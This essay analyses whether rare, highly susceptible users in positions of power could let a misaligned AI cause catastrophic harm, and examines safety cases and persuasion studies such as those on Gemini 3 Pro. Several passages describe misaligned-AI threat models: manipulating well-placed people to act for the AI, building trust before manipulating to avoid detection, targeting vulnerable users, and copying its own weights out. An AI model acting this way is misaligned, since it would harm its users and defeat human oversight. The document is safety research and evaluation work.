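# Rare susceptible and well-placed users as a route for AI influence in large deployments

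## The claim that a model cannot do harm through people, and the objection from rare users

Large language models are the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before a developer releases a new one, its safety staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, try to establish whether the model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping to start an epidemic or by escaping human control. They often conclude that the model lacks the means. That conclusion must also hold for harm the model could cause through its users. Developers can support it by citing experiments in which a conversation with a model influences the average participant only modestly.

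Critics reply that rare users matter more than the average participant. A widely used model talks with hundreds of millions of people. It could fail with nearly all of them and still do great harm if it succeeded with a few who are unusually easy to influence and who hold money, access, authority or expertise. Whether the critics are right depends partly on statistics, partly on psychology, and partly on how well banks, laboratories, governments and AI companies withstand the failure of a single person.

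### Misaligned models and safety cases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, calls a model misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of the people who build it, use it or are affected by it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a system that independently pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. The narrower sense is the relevant one here, since a chatbot that is only rude or unreliable would be unlikely to steer a treasurer or a laboratory technician towards a particular act.

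Such a goal can arise without anyone intending harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one throughout training, so the difference became visible only when the circumstances changed.

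A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system in a given use keeps risk at an acceptable level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and car makers and healthcare bodies were among those that adopted them later. Because a safety case covers a given use, evidence that a model is safe for two hundred paid testers does not automatically carry over to the general public.

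An inability argument is the part of a safety case meant to show that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. Dassanayake and colleagues distinguish it from a control argument, which holds that safeguards would stop the attempt, and a trustworthiness argument, which holds that the model would not make one. Inability arguments appeal to developers because they don't require knowing the model's goals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases for the most advanced models would probably rest on inability, and that developers would need other arguments once their models crossed the relevant capability thresholds.

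In practice the evidence comes from tests. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example of a pass mark for manipulation, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task, over a wide range of settings and human targets. This is strict by the standards of psychology experiments, but a model that only just met it could still succeed in nearly one attempt in a thousand. Passing is therefore reassuring only alongside a further claim about how many people the model will meet and what any one of them could do.

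Feakins and colleagues criticise arguments of this type more generally. Aircraft engineers judge an aeroplane's safety by decisions taken throughout its design, with testing as one step among many, so the absence of a crash in tests is not enough. AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case", but much of their work justifies releasing a finished model on the ground that nobody found a dangerous behaviour. An inability argument of that kind is only as strong as the tests' power to find the behaviour.

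### Acting through other people

Influence matters to an inability argument because a person can supply what the model lacks. Suppose tests show convincingly that a model cannot open a laboratory freezer or approve a bank transfer. If the model could get a technician to open the freezer or a treasurer to approve the transfer, tests of its own abilities would have missed that route to harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, an AI acting against human interests would need people to affect the physical world and would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware.

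*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which a model tried to get a person to act for it, but human vigilance stopped the attempt. Specialists surveyed for the paper disagreed sharply about how effective such persuasion would be.

### Persuasion, susceptibility and leverage

Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation* recounts how Mercier, a cognitive scientist, met a well-dressed stranger in the street. The man said he was a doctor, late for an urgent appointment and without his wallet, and asked for 20 euros for a taxi. Mercier gave him the money in exchange for a business card. When he later called the number on the card, nobody answered.

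Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does, such as the request for taxi money. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning. The false story and the hurry left Mercier reasoning from invented facts with little chance to check them. A friend who truthfully says he lost his wallet and asks for the same 20 euros persuades without manipulating.

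The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Dassanayake and colleagues count bribes and threats as manipulation, although a person who takes a bribe may be reasoning well. The label is secondary when arguing that a model cannot do harm through people. If a treasurer approves a disastrous transfer, it makes little difference to the outcome whether a lie, a bribe or a sincere-sounding argument led him to do so.

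Suppose the stranger tries his story on a hundred passers-by, and three of them each hand over 20 euros they would otherwise have kept. The average effect is the difference in mean outcome between people exposed to the attempt and a comparison group. Here it is a loss of 60 cents per person, but three people lost 20 euros each and the other ninety-seven lost nothing. Susceptibility is how much a given attempt would change what a person believes or does. The three were susceptible to this story on this day, and might have ignored a different one.

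Leverage is how much a person could do for or against a harmful outcome through money, access, authority or expertise. A pedestrian with 20 euros in his pocket has very little. He has much more at work if he can sign for a company's accounts, and a false story told to him over the telephone could cost the company millions. People can also have leverage through others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that influencing the leaders of a strongly hierarchical government or corporation is enough, because they direct everyone below them.

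### The objection in six premises

Average effects in current experiments are real but limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two large studies of opinions on policy issues, in which AI-written text moved participants by about 9 percentage points and conversation with a model by about 12. Such effects can last. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the influence of the AI conversations, though much weaker, was still detectable five to ten months later. A critic of the inability argument can accept all of these figures. The objection rests on six premises:

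1. The effects of an attempt at influence differ between people, and for a few people they are very large.
2. A deployed model talks with enough people to meet some of those few.
3. The model can put the difference to use, either by recognising the susceptible or by acting the same way towards everyone until it succeeds with someone.
4. Some users have the leverage to turn influence into grave harm.
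5. Some people are both susceptible and well placed.
6. The harm occurs before anyone notices the attempts and stops them.

Premises 1, 2 and 5 are statistical claims about the spread of effects around the average, the number of people a model reaches, and the overlap between two traits in a population. An average loss of 60 cents does not determine the spread, because the average is the same whether everyone in a crowd of 100 lost 60 cents or three people lost 20 euros each and the rest lost nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the weekly users of ChatGPT alone at 700 million, so even a trait found in one person in a million would occur in several hundred of them. Why some people respond so strongly is a psychological question, and premise 1 is more credible if psychologists can identify the cause.

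Premise 3, the most purely psychological of the six, depends on whether susceptibility shows in what people write to a chatbot and whether a single approach can work on many different people. There is some evidence that models can recognize susceptible users. Dassanayake and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the vulnerable ones and behave properly with the rest.

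Premises 4 and 6 are about institutions. Whether a user has the leverage to do grave harm depends on rules as much as rank, for example whether a transfer needs one signature or two. Whether anyone notices in time depends on colleagues, the developer's monitoring and how quickly either can act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that some people are hard to persuade, and that each approach to one of them may give away part of the AI's plan. The paper also suggests that an AI might lower this risk by building trust over a long period before attempting any manipulation, or by limiting itself to small nudges when a person is already choosing between two options.

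This difficulty ties premise 3 to premise 6. A model that can recognise susceptible people needs few attempts and leaves few witnesses. A model that tries the same approach on everyone will fail almost every time, and each person it fails to influence may complain, publish the conversation or alert the developer. Critics who doubt that a model can read people well, and so rely on indiscriminate attempts, therefore have to explain why nobody would raise the alarm.

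The objection needs all six premises. Without the overlap in premise 5, for instance, a model could still seriously harm vulnerable users one at a time, but that would not be the catastrophe that the safety case is supposed to exclude. Without premise 6, the developer would withdraw the model after the first complaints, before the well-placed user received the decisive message.

The objection from rare users depends on six conditions all holding, which makes it fragile as a prediction. In a safety case, however, the developer bears the burden of proof. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses the word "defeater" for a challenge that explains why the evidence may not support a claim, and the objection fits that description. Critics need only show that the developer's evidence does not rule out any of the six conditions. The developer can answer them by ruling out just one, but must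 do so with a level of confidence that matches the stakes.

Dassanayake and colleagues give, as an example of a risk limit, a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company. If the six premises were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of being true, the probability that all six hold would be one in a million. If each had an even chance, the probability would be one in 64. The comparison is rough, since the limit is an annual rate for one specific event. The calculation also probably understates the chance that all six hold, because the premises are unlikely to be independent. A model skilled enough to pick out susceptible people would presumably also be better at escaping notice. The developer cannot reduce the figure by adding that the model would probably never try, because an inability argument already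 assumes that it tries.

### Con artists, gullible people and adaptation

The objection concerns occasional slips in vigilance, so it doesn't require people to be generally gullible. Many people will still find it implausible, because every society has contained skilled deceivers and people who believe them, some of them in high positions, and societies have coped. Serious scholarship supports this intuition. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviewed the evidence from psychology and social science and rejected the old view that humans are strongly gullible. People check a message against what they already believe and adjust their trust to the competence and goodwill of the source. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier also argued that mass persuasion by politicians, preachers or advertisers is very hard and almost never produces big changes in public opinion.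 He thinks people are, if anything, too hard to influence. His own loss of 20 euros doesn't refute this, since a generally vigilant population can include people who slip now and then.

This vigilance may not work as well against a machine. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts Mercier's conclusion for human speakers, reasoning that fluency and confidence are useful signs of reliability because people who are confidently wrong damage their reputations over time. A language model can be fluent and confident with nothing at stake. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) also assumes that people are not gullible, yet still reaches the finding in its title.

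The second half of the intuition is that societies adapt. The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a sceptical friend's view that software stays open to a new exploit until someone repairs it, whereas people notice strange happenings and push back. The essay answers that some adults can already be swayed, as shown by people who have developed delusions in long exchanges with chatbots, and that an AI could support many human proxies and drop those who make no progress. A similar exchange follows the forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*. One commenter observes that politicians have always had biased technical advisers, which has been a problem but "has not been deadly to democracies". The post's author replies that a human adviser could reach few decision makers, who still did most of the checking themselves, and that AI advisers may change both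 conditions. Both sides argue from analogy and offer no measurements.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds reasons why manipulation may be harder outside the laboratory. Being wrong has more serious consequences in real life than in an experiment, people hear competing views, and anyone trying to influence them must first get their attention. The last reason has little force for a chat assistant, because users seek it out. The other two do count, but they give much less protection to users who are isolated or rely on the assistant for most of their information than to typical users.

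Adaptation also takes time, and it usually follows losses. Banks and their customers learn to recognise a fraud after some of them have fallen for it. This works tolerably well when the damage comes as many small losses, as with taxi money and most ordinary fraud, because others can learn from the early victims. But it works badly when a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe, unless earlier failed attempts have already given warning.

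## How persuasion studies are used as evidence that a model is safe

Google's safety rules include a threshold for harm through persuasion, and the company's use of it is a clear example of how an experiment on ordinary people becomes a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company handles severe risks from its most advanced systems. The framework relies mainly on critical capability levels, which are degrees of ability at which a model without extra safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm.

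Under Google's framework, a model reaches the level for harmful manipulation when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has the same wording that Google applied to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google still calls the level exploratory and describes research on the subject as nascent.

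### From a test result to a release

Google tests a new frontier model before its first public release and compares the results with an alert threshold, which should give a warning before any model reaches a critical level. If the model has reached no critical level, Google accepts the risk of releasing it because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a severe outcome (an inability argument). A model that does reach a critical level needs a full safety case before release. The decision to release a model without one therefore depends heavily on what the tests can rule out.

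The definition can be read in two ways. "Systematically" suggests that a model must change minds regularly, so a model that persuaded only one user in a million would probably fall below the level. But the definition also refers to expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a very rare success could count if it led to an enormous loss. Google's published manipulation tests compare groups of participants, which fits the first reading much better.

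Google classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning harm by people who use a model against others. Its capability levels for misaligned models cover stealth, situational awareness and the automation of AI research. The manipulation tests are still relevant to misalignment, because a model that cannot persuade people when told to presumably cannot do so on its own initiative. The threshold is harder to apply to misalignment. Google recommends only moderate protection against theft of a highly manipulative model, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That expectation is reasonable for mass propaganda, but much less so when a model persuades an official who acts the same day.

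### The Gemini 3 Pro result

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. One group discussed a topic with a chatbot that researchers had told to win them over to a particular position, using manipulative techniques if it chose. The comparison group read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and afterwards, and the researchers recorded whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

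On most measures, the chatbot had a statistically significantly larger effect than the cards. Gemini 3 Pro did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither came near the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often, but Google saw no sign that this made it more effective. Google concluded that the model had some ability to influence people but had not reached the critical level, and released it.

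In the same report, Google reasons differently about hacking. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges and crossed the alert threshold, but Google placed it below the critical level because it solved none of 13 newer, more realistic challenges from beginning to end. Failure at a simulated attack is good evidence of inability, since a real attack is presumably at least as hard. In the persuasion experiment, the model succeeded at the simulated task, so the claim of inability rests on the success being too small and on the assumption that people with more to lose would resist better. That assumption is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because its participants had little to lose.

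The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that the new model adds little to whatever risk the old one posed, but it doesn't measure that earlier risk. An experiment with a few hundred participants can also easily miss a modest difference between two models. A series of models could therefore become much more persuasive over several generations, even if no experiment detected a difference between one model and the next.

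Google also reports that outside evaluators sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. This is evidence about what the model will write for a malicious user, but it gives little indication of how readers would respond.

### Ten thousand participants in three countries

In March 2026, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues published a much larger study of the same model, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They assigned about a third of the participants to read cards and the rest to talk with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison isolates what the chatbot added to ordinary biased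 information.

The chatbot had a hidden goal in every conversation, such as winning support for a policy or directing money towards a risky fund. In half of the conversations, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques ("explicit steering"). In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent information.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a view as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale it already favoured, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint in the direction the chatbot or the cards were promoting. They then tested behaviour in two ways. They asked participants to make a commitment that involved no money, such as signing a petition or agreeing to see a financial or health adviser, and to give up or risk part of a small bonus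 by donating it, investing it or exchanging it for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The table gives the results as odds ratios for explicit steering against cards, with 95% confidence intervals. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who do not. The odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other, so 1 means no difference. In finance, 316 of 644 people under explicit steering strengthened their view, compared with 99 of 588 who read cards. The odds are 0.96 and 0.20, and the ratio is 4.76. The shares are 49% and 17%, so the outcome was about three times as common under explicit steering, a smaller difference than the odds ratio might suggest.

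| Domain | View strengthened | View flipped | Commitment without money | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The chatbot changed beliefs more than behaviour. On public policy, about 40% of participants agreed to sign the petition after explicit steering, against 34% after reading cards. The share who donated was 15%, against 12%, a difference that could be due to chance. In finance, where the chatbot was most effective, 62% invested some of their extra bonus, against 52% of those who read cards.

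The conversation in that last study evidently made people readier to act, but the result does not show that it made them act against their own interests. American and British participants could see their extra dollar or pound double, stay the same or lose half its value. If gains and losses were equally likely, the bet was favorable on average.

Health was the chatbot's weakest domain. Without explicit steering, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view (odds ratio 0.73). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health may have made it less engaging, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less helpful there. The health cards, written as comments from a focus group, were also unusually effective. They strengthened the views of 58% of the people who could show this effect, against 17% in finance. Some of the gap between finance and health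 therefore reflects the cards, and a developer that wanted a reassuring result could get one by choosing a persuasive comparison.

The researchers also had another model count manipulative techniques in the conversations about public policy. These techniques appeared in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% without it, yet the two versions had similar effects on participants in that domain. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of view, and attacks on outsiders with larger ones, but these correlations may reflect which participants provoked which replies. Still, the results suggest that a developer cannot show that a model is unpersuasive by pointing out that it rarely uses these techniques.

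Results in one country or domain did not reliably predict results in another. India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. This weakens the November 2025 finding, which came only from British participants and used petitions and donations like those in the public-policy experiments. Google's critical level covers high-stakes contexts in general, and in finance the same model later proved far more effective relative to cards. The later result shows that the November evidence was narrow, but not that Google should have placed the model at the critical level, because stakes of a dollar are far from severe harm.

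Akbulut and colleagues note, as further limits, that participants knew they were in an online study, that nobody could suffer real harm, and that the conversations were in text. They leave to future work companionship, romance and mental health, where people may be more open to influence, as well as highly personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable populations. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, published the same day, King (2026) cautioned on Google DeepMind's behalf that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. She said the company was looking for an ethical way to study subjects such as deeply held personal beliefs, where users might be more susceptible. The inability claim therefore has the least support for the users critics worry about.

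### Political opinions, expert persuaders and donations

The largest body of evidence concerns political opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues that later appeared in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and left participants an average of 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

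Several findings favour the inability argument. In the one experiment with a follow-up, the effect faded to between 36% and 42% of its original size after a month. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's age, party and initial opinion, added less than half a point on average. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. The models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims, and instructions to use psychological strategies such as storytelling worked less well than instructions to supply information. A developer could fairly describe this as ordinary argument, made quickly and fluently.

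An inability argument has to rest on an estimate of the most a model could do, which is higher than the average across all the models and instructions in an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved participants by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. They also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would persuade best, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, as much as a leading commercial model had without it. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

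The successor study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants, again in text. Random members of the public moved opinions 4.7 points more than a neutral conversation did. The best performers from a persuasion tournament moved them 7.2 points more, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. The AI models beat each of these groups by 4.6 to 8.2 points. Eight hours of practice against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' performance. Of the participants who started out opposed, 48% ended up on the AI's side, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

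The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from the volume of text it produces. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters. Someone making a safety argument could infer that AI has no special persuasive power and just produces more words. They could also point out that a deployed chatbot doesn't have these limits, so people will be talking to a version that can write faster and at greater length.

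The follow-up is the strongest evidence for the view that these effects are minor. Among participants the researchers reached again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. This decline matters a great deal for elections, where an opinion has to last until polling day.

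The fading of persuasive effects over time protects less against harms that take a single act. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per participant and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on the new decision, but the original donations had already been made. The result shows that persuading someone to act can matter even if the effect doesn't last. The parallel with a treasurer or a technician is loose, though, because giving a few pence to a well-known charity is easy and commendable.

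### How other developers and regulators treat persuasion

Google's formal threshold is one approach among several. OpenAI listed persuasion among four tracked risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It removed persuasion from the list in the April 2025 version, choosing to address it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Akbulut and colleagues note that several developers mention manipulation or related concepts in public documents, and cite a Meta model card, Anthropic's 2024 work on measuring persuasiveness, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave.

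These documents support different arguments in a safety case. A measurement of persuasiveness can support a claim about what a model is able to do. A rule against manipulating users concerns how the model should behave, so it belongs to a trustworthiness argument, and limits on use belong to a control argument. A developer that neither tests for persuasion nor sets a threshold for it has no evidence that its model is unable to cause harm by influencing people, even if it has such evidence for biology or hacking. It has to rely on the other kinds of argument or assume that persuasion poses no catastrophic risk.

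Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and that the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Researchers cannot ethically inflict significant harm on participants to measure it. Developers and regulators must therefore rely on small, safe substitutes and judge how closely these resemble the real harm.

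### The case for averages

Despite these difficulties, there are good reasons to build a safety test on average effects, the first being that experimenters can measure them. If experimenters randomly assign participants to talk with the model or read cards, the two groups will be alike on average, and any difference in their later opinions beyond chance variation is due to the conversation. Experimenters don't need to know what a particular participant would have thought otherwise, which nobody can observe. An examiner who instead selected the participants who had changed most would partly be selecting people who had clicked carelessly or changed their minds for other reasons.

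Averages also let researchers compare models. Google could test Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on the same task, and Hackenburg and colleagues could plot the persuasiveness of many models against the computing power used to train them. A developer can fix a threshold before seeing the results, and an outside evaluator can repeat the test. King reports that Google DeepMind has released its materials for this purpose. Results from different studies are much harder to compare. The control group in the political experiments had no persuasive conversation, whereas the cards used for comparison in Google's experiments were themselves persuasive, so the 9.4-point effect in the former cannot be compared directly with the odds ratio of 1.46 in the latter.

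For some harms, the average effect is also all that is needed. The total change in a population equals the number of people reached multiplied by the average effect on them, regardless of who changed their minds, why, or how unevenly the effect is spread. Suppose a tenth of a country's voters discuss a referendum with a chatbot, and their agreement with one side rises by an average of 9.4 points. Average agreement across the whole electorate then rises by 0.94 points. If the effect on those voters shrinks to 1.9 points by polling day, the rise across the electorate is 0.19 points. Points of agreement are not votes, but even a change this small could decide a very close referendum.

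Arguments based on persuasion studies are often weakest on the number of people reached. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites evidence that, across digital content, exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does. Both studies of political opinion raise doubts about whether people outside a paid survey would sit through a long argument about policy. A critic who fears mass propaganda should therefore worry at least as much about how many people a chatbot talks with as about how persuasive it is.

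The same reasoning applies to any harm that adds up across people, such as small donations to a dishonest cause or a general loss of trust in vaccines. If the sample resembles the public and the test brings out the model's full ability, a low average effect is good evidence against such harms. It is much weaker evidence against a harm that one person could cause alone, because that harm does not depend on the total effect across all users.

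## What an average effect says about individuals

If a conversation with a chatbot moves opinions by an average of 5 points on a 100-point scale, every participant may have moved 5 points, or one in ten may have moved 50 points while the rest did not move. A safety test that reports only the average cannot distinguish these cases, even though some people's views changed drastically in the second. Whether a small average rules out large individual changes depends on how much the effect varies from person to person.

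### Why nobody can observe an individual effect

The effect of a conversation on one person is the difference between what she thinks or does afterwards and what she would have thought or done without it. Researchers can observe only one of the two. Suppose a woman rates a policy at 40, talks with a chatbot and then rates it at 60. The conversation may have moved her 20 points, or she may have answered carelessly the first time. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, describes an experiment as a comparison of two states of the world, one in which everybody receives a message and one in which nobody does. Surveys can record a person's age but not her response to a message, so researchers have to settle for averages over groups.

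Comparing a person's answers before and after a conversation does not show how much the conversation changed that person's view. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. Some Polish participants who had said they were 100% certain to vote gave a lower figure afterwards. Lin and colleagues attributed this to regression to the mean, since an answer of 100 can only stay the same or fall. Every individual change score includes this kind of drift. A comparison group removes it from the average but not from any one participant's score.

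EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide for experimenters, treats the question as one about the variance of individual effects. A related measure, the standard deviation, is how far individual effects typically lie from their average. It is 0 points in the crowd where everyone moved 5 points and 15 points in the crowd where one in ten moved 50.

The average limits how common strong responders can be, provided nobody moves away from the message. If the average is 5 points, at most one person in ten can have moved 50 points or more, because a larger share would raise the average above 5. With the 9.4-point average that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for political conversations, the limit is about 19 in a hundred. For the limit to be one in a thousand, the average would have to be 0.05 points, far below that found in any of the AI persuasion studies described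 so far.

The limit no longer holds if some people react against the message. An average of 5 points also results when a fifth of the participants move 50 points towards the message, half move 10 points away from it and the rest do not move.

### Bell curves and heavy tails

In a bell curve, or normal distribution, most values lie close to the average, and values become rare very quickly farther from it. Extreme values are far more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. The difference is clearest in the number of people beyond a high threshold.

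In an invented example, a chatbot urges people to spend money on a worthless product. It raises spending by an average of £5 per person, with a standard deviation of £10. The table shows how many people in a million would spend at least a given amount extra because of the chatbot, first if the effects followed a bell curve and then if they followed a common heavy-tailed curve (Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom) with the same average and standard deviation.

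| Extra spending caused by the chatbot | Bell curve | Heavy-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| £15 or more | 159,000 | 91,000 |
| £50 or more | 3 | 2,200 |
| £100 or more | 0 | 240 |

At a threshold of £15, the heavy-tailed population has fewer people beyond the threshold than the bell-curve population, so a researcher who looked only at moderate effects would think it slightly safer. But at £50 the heavy-tailed population has several hundred times as many people beyond the threshold, and at £100 the bell-curve population has practically nobody. An inability argument based only on the average and standard deviation would be identical for the two populations.

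Researchers can't work out the number of extreme responders from the average effect without knowing how effects are distributed. They would have to observe the extremes directly or have good reasons, from psychology or earlier data, to assume a particular distribution. The best-developed evidence on how persuasive effects vary from person to person comes from political science, and most of it suggests that they vary little.

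### Similar averages across very different groups

Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that Democrats and Republicans, young and old, and people with more and less education all respond to persuasive information in the same direction and by about the same amount. The effect of reading an opinion piece or watching an advertisement is small, typically about 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation. His claim covers facts and arguments but not signals about which side a group is on, such as news that a party's leaders support a bill. Those signals can push members of rival parties in opposite directions.

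One of Coppock's experiments used a newspaper article of about 1,000 words in which Senator Rand Paul proposed replacing the American tax code with a flat tax of 14.5%. Coppock and two collaborators randomly assigned participants to read it or not, then asked everyone to rate their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among 860 people recruited from an online marketplace for small jobs, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, including congressional staff, journalists and lawyers, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29.

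Coppock reads these results as parallel movement because all four groups moved towards the article despite large differences in their starting opinions. Yet the Republican effect was about twice the Democratic one in both samples. He concedes that the strict version of his claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is false, but says the differences rarely matter politically. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a written panel discussion of the book, the political scientist John Sides asked whether it would still count as parallel persuasion if one party moved two or three times as far as the other. That depends on what the claim is used for. As Sides noted, unequal movement can bring the parties closer together or drive them further apart, so a factor of two can matter in politics. It makes little difference to a safety case, which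 has to account for people who respond a hundred times as strongly.

The milder version of Coppock's claim, that messages do not backfire, has stronger support. In the 20 experiments of his 2016 dissertation, he found no subgroup that moved away from the information, whether he defined the groups by demographic traits, earlier opinions or both. This helps the developer, because the limit on strong responders holds only if few people react against the message. But a group that moved towards a message on average may still include individuals who moved away from it.

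Political advertising shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. An advertisement moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points on average, and this average effect had a standard deviation of 2 points across experiments. Viewers' party and the content of the advertisement made little difference. The effect could have varied much more between viewers within an experiment.

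### What targeting can reveal

If people differed greatly in what persuades them, campaigns should gain a lot by matching messages to individuals. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) measured that gain. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the study randomly divided more than 5,000 people into four groups. The control group saw plain facts. The second saw messages chosen to suit their age, gender and party, the third saw messages picked at random from the same set, and the fourth saw the single message that had done best in earlier tests.

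Targeting outperformed the other strategies on immigration, but its advantage varied considerably between policies. Matching on several traits worked no better than matching on one, and MIT Sloan gives the combination of ideology, age and moral values as an example. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no gain from messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

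These results count against the idea that each person has a hidden weakness that a well-informed persuader can find from a short profile. They have much less bearing on whether some people are easier to persuade in general. Suppose one person in ten responds ten times as strongly as everyone else to every message. The message that works best on the rest then also works best on that tenth, so tailoring messages gains nothing even though people differ enormously in susceptibility. Microtargeting experiments test whether different messages work best on different people, and a model could exploit the highly susceptible tenth without any such difference.

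### Where researchers do find differences

Lin and colleagues used a causal forest to look for differences between people in their election experiments. This algorithm repeatedly divides participants by traits they reported beforehand to find groups whose average effects differ. In Canada they gave it 19 traits, including income, religious belief, political interest and everyday use of AI. They then estimated the effects on participants whose data the algorithm had not yet used, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance patterns for real ones.

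In Canada, trust in AI best predicted the size of the effect, and people who trusted AI more shifted more. In Poland, the best predictor was age, with smaller effects among older participants. Lin and colleagues ran this analysis after the fact and call it exploratory, and the best predictor differed between the two countries, so the analysis is better evidence that effects vary than of who is most susceptible. Later research on susceptibility is more informative on that point.

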